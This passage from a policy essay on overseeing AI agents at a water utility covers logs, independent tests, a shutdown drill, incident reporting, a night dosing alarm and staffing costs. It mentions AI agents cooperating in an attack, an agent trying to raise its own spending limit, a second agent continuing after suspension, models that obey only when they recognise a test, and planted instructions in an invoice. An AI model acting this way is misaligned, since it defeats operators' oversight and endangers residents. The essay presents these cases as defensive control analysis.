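But a duty to keep "adequate" logs would be hard to enforce today. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents' logs can be so large and repetitive that it is difficult to find anything useful in them. NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems in use, and according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the institute is still planning its work on how logging practices should change. Until there is a standard, the law would work better if it listed the specific records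 required.

### Independent tests

Someone other than the utility and the vendor should then test the whole arrangement. CISA advises operators to start with equipment built for testing, then move to realistic systems that include real hardware, before deploying anything in the live plant. The testers might connect a spare pump controller to a simulated plant, then freeze a sensor at a false value, hide instructions in a supplier's invoice and cut the agent's connection halfway through an order.

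The utility passes if no unsafe dose reaches the pump, even when the agent proposes one. This is much easier to check than whether the agent is trustworthy, because barriers and procedures behave more predictably than a model. Testers also have to test the operators, since a person who enters whatever the agent proposes would defeat the isolation.

The inspector needs a dated report that gives the model version, the agent's permissions, every failure and how the utility fixed it. Senior managers should also have signed off on the remaining risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes federal advice from 16 October 2026 that recommends outside auditors and approval by senior leaders. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) The advice is mainly for organisations that train and evaluate advanced models, but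 it may also apply to those that deploy them.

### The stand-down drill

Before it needs to stop its agent, a utility should know that it can. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has no access to any system and has ceased all activity. Under the proposal, agents would get no system access until the organisation was sure that they would stop.

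The drill needs both checks because an inactive agent with a valid password could start again, and an order the agent scheduled may still be in the supplier's system after its password is revoked.

The article also insists on testing agents together, because OpenAI's agents cooperated in the July attack on Hugging Face. Suppose the utility's product in fact consists of three agents. One watches the sensors and gives jobs to the others, which handle purchasing and dosing advice. A drill could go like this:

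1. Testers give all three agents realistic work in a copy of the system with dummy accounts, so that the purchasing agent is halfway through an order.
2. The operator tells the sensor agent to stop, and the testers record whether the other two also stop.
3. Staff revoke every credential the agents hold, including any tokens they have passed to each other, and block their network connections.
4. A tester tries each of the old credentials from another computer. All of them should fail.
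5. The testers watch the supplier's, database's and network's own records until after the next scheduled job, looking for any action that came after the stop.
6. The plant's staff work a full shift without the agents.

The utility should fail the drill if any agent acts after step 3, even if all three obeyed in step 2. Cancelling a model's password is more reliable than relying on its obedience, because it works even on a model that obeys only when it recognises a test. The dummy accounts also solve a practical problem with the proposal, since a realistic drill requires some access but the agents aren't supposed to have any until they pass.

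Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* shows why the testers need outside records. In its hypothetical, a military officer suspends an agent that redirects shipments and sees the order confirmed on screen, but a second agent keeps changing shipments through a separate service. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop raised the related problem that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services.

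Stopping everything at once can cause problems too. The purchasing agent might already have cancelled an old order without placing the new one, so staff need a list of unfinished jobs. Japan AISI, Japan's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that cannot see or contain an AI failure may suspend far more than necessary. Saul recommends deciding beforehand what an organisation can isolate without halting its operations, and what harm doing nothing would cause. The utility might decide to cut off purchasing at the first sign of trouble but keep the sensor agent running, because it only reads data.

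As evidence, the inspector can ask for the time of the stop order, the time of the last recorded action and the result for each credential. An unannounced drill would provide better evidence, because a utility can prepare for a drill if it knows the date.

### Reporting incidents

A reporting law could borrow the October advice's definition of a "control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise either the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The examples include unauthorised use of physical equipment and unauthorised payments, and this agent could conceivably do either.

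The definition leaves out actions that an attacker causes through prompt injection, because it counts those as instructed. That makes sense for researchers studying why a model misbehaved, but it would be a mistake in a law about drinking water. Residents face the same danger whether the agent misread a sensor or followed a forged email, and the utility may not know for weeks which happened. The duty to report should therefore depend on what the agent did, whatever the cause.

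Eurasia Review suggests that each report cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. A near-miss report might describe an agent that was supposed to reorder chlorine but tried to raise its own spending limit, which the ordering system refused. The inspector can compare such reports with the refused actions in the logs. A utility with 40 refused attempts and no near-miss reports would have to explain the discrepancy.

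A utility would also need to tell the health authorities about a possible dosing error within hours, though it could send the full analysis later. By contrast, TechRadar reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

Before restarting the agent, the utility should check that its monitoring, logs and shutdown mechanism work. The October advice also recommends replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

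### A night alarm with one operator on duty

At 2:40 a.m., the chlorine reading at the plant's outlet drops sharply. The agent proposes raising the chlorine dose from 2 to 4 milligrams per litre. The affected water will enter the mains in two minutes, and the plant's only operator is checking a pump three minutes' walk away.

If the reading is right, waiting sends poorly disinfected water to the town, but if the sensor is faulty, doubling the dose sends out far too much chlorine. An operator who ran back to the screen with ten seconds left could click "approve" but would have no time to check the second sensor. The log would record a person's approval, which would mostly give the utility someone to blame.

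The utility has three ways to handle the alarm:

| | Approval by the operator | Action within a range set beforehand | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first two minutes | Nothing changes | The agent raises the dose to 2.2, the top of its range | A fixed rule takes effect |
| If the operator is away | Fails | Works for small changes | Works |
| If the sensor is wrong | The operator may notice, given time | The error stays within the range | The controller compares two sensors |
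| What it requires | Someone close to the screen all night | A route from the agent to the pump, and limits outside the agent | Working equipment and staff who know it |

Letting the agent set the dose within a preset range weakens its isolation, because it then needs a route into the control network, even if a gateway accepts only a single number from 1.8 to 2.2. The limits also have to be fixed values. If the limit were a 5% increase per change, ten changes in a row would raise the dose by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). In this emergency, a dose of 2.2 might be too low to help if the reading was right. The range is better suited to saving chemicals in normal operation, when a small mistake does little harm. Letting the agent set the dose in an emergency would also go against CISA's advice on language models.

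For the first two minutes, the conventional controller is the best choice. If both sensors show low chlorine, it could raise the dose by a fixed amount that engineers have already tested. If the sensors disagree, it could close the outlet and supply the town from a tank of treated water. If the tank holds four hours of water, the operator has time to find the fault, consult the agent's analysis and phone the chemist before making a decision.

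This suggests a rule should require operators to look for ways to make a decision less urgent before claiming an exemption from approval. A storage tank is expensive, but many plants may already have one.

The utility also needs the conventional controller because it could lose access to the agent's model, however well the agent behaves. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes how a US export control order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, which cut off British users without warning. A plant that relied on one of those models and had no other way to run would have been unable to operate that day, even if it had complied with the law.

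### Who would do the approving

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, two American officials disagreed about whether organisations can staff this kind of oversight. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because government cutbacks had left his department without the staff or contractors for it (FedScoop, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that the human "has always to be in the loop" (MeriTalk, 2026).

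Rojas would give agents minimal privileges, monitor the network continuously and have the agents report back to staff. He would let them work without a person only where an agency has a strong risk management framework, has analysed its networks, and keeps a buffer zone between its own systems and the outside, as he said his department does. Phogat compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult is still responsible for what happens.

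The two positions are easier to reconcile for a water utility than they sound. Rojas is right about sensor readings and routine orders, where a reviewer would spend all day approving things that hardly matter, but Phogat is right about the chlorine dose, where decisions are few and a mistake could make thousands of people ill. Neither official is reported to have distinguished between these kinds of action.

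However, Rojas' alternative also needs people. Continuous monitoring helps only if someone responds when it finds a problem at 2:40 a.m., and a small utility may have none of the protections he listed. A staff shortage could equally be a reason to give the agent less to do, and an organisation that cannot afford anyone to review its most dangerous actions probably should not hand those actions to an agent. But without the agent, the same overstretched staff would do the work alone, and tired people also make dosing errors.

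### What it would cost

The cost of compliance is unclear. CISA mentions higher maintenance and documentation costs but gives no figures, and neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk reports what a human reviewer would cost the two departments. A legislature would need better cost data before setting the duties, especially for small operators.

Keeping one extra person on duty at all times would cost a smaller utility more per customer. A week has 168 hours, so the job takes at least four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs $90,000 a year, the total is roughly $450,000 a year, or $7.50 for each of this utility's 60,000 customers. A utility with 3,000 customers would need the same five people and would have to charge each customer $150 a year.

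Ten utilities of that smaller size could share a night desk, which would cut the cost to $15 per customer. But the staff would know each plant less well, and a storm could set off alarms at all ten plants at once.

Testers could also be scarce. If an independent test takes one person four weeks, a tester who works 44 weeks a year can do 11. A country with 2,000 utilities would then need about 180 testers to test each one once a year. If each utility also had to retest after two model updates a year, the country would need about 545. Kevin Walsh, who leads an IT and cybersecurity team at the US Government Accountability Office, told the October conference that the government lacks enough oversight and ability to truly understand the technology. He gave no numbers, but his warning makes it doubtful that hundreds of qualified testers are available.

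Vendors could carry some of this burden. If a vendor sold a standard package that an outside body had already tested, each utility would have to test only its own connections, permissions and staff. A utility that customised the package heavily would lose this benefit.

A small utility can reduce its compliance costs most by giving the agent less authority. Suppose the agent only reads exported data and drafts orders, which a clerk then places. It has no supplier account, no spending power and no connection to the pumps, so the inventory fits on a page and the stand-down drill takes an afternoon. CISA advises operators to consider whether established technology meets their needs before they buy AI. For a plant with 3,000 customers and a reliable controller, established technology often might. If the law scaled its duties to an agent's authority, as Tsipursky's ladder does, the utility could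 limit the agent's authority and avoid most of the cost of compliance.
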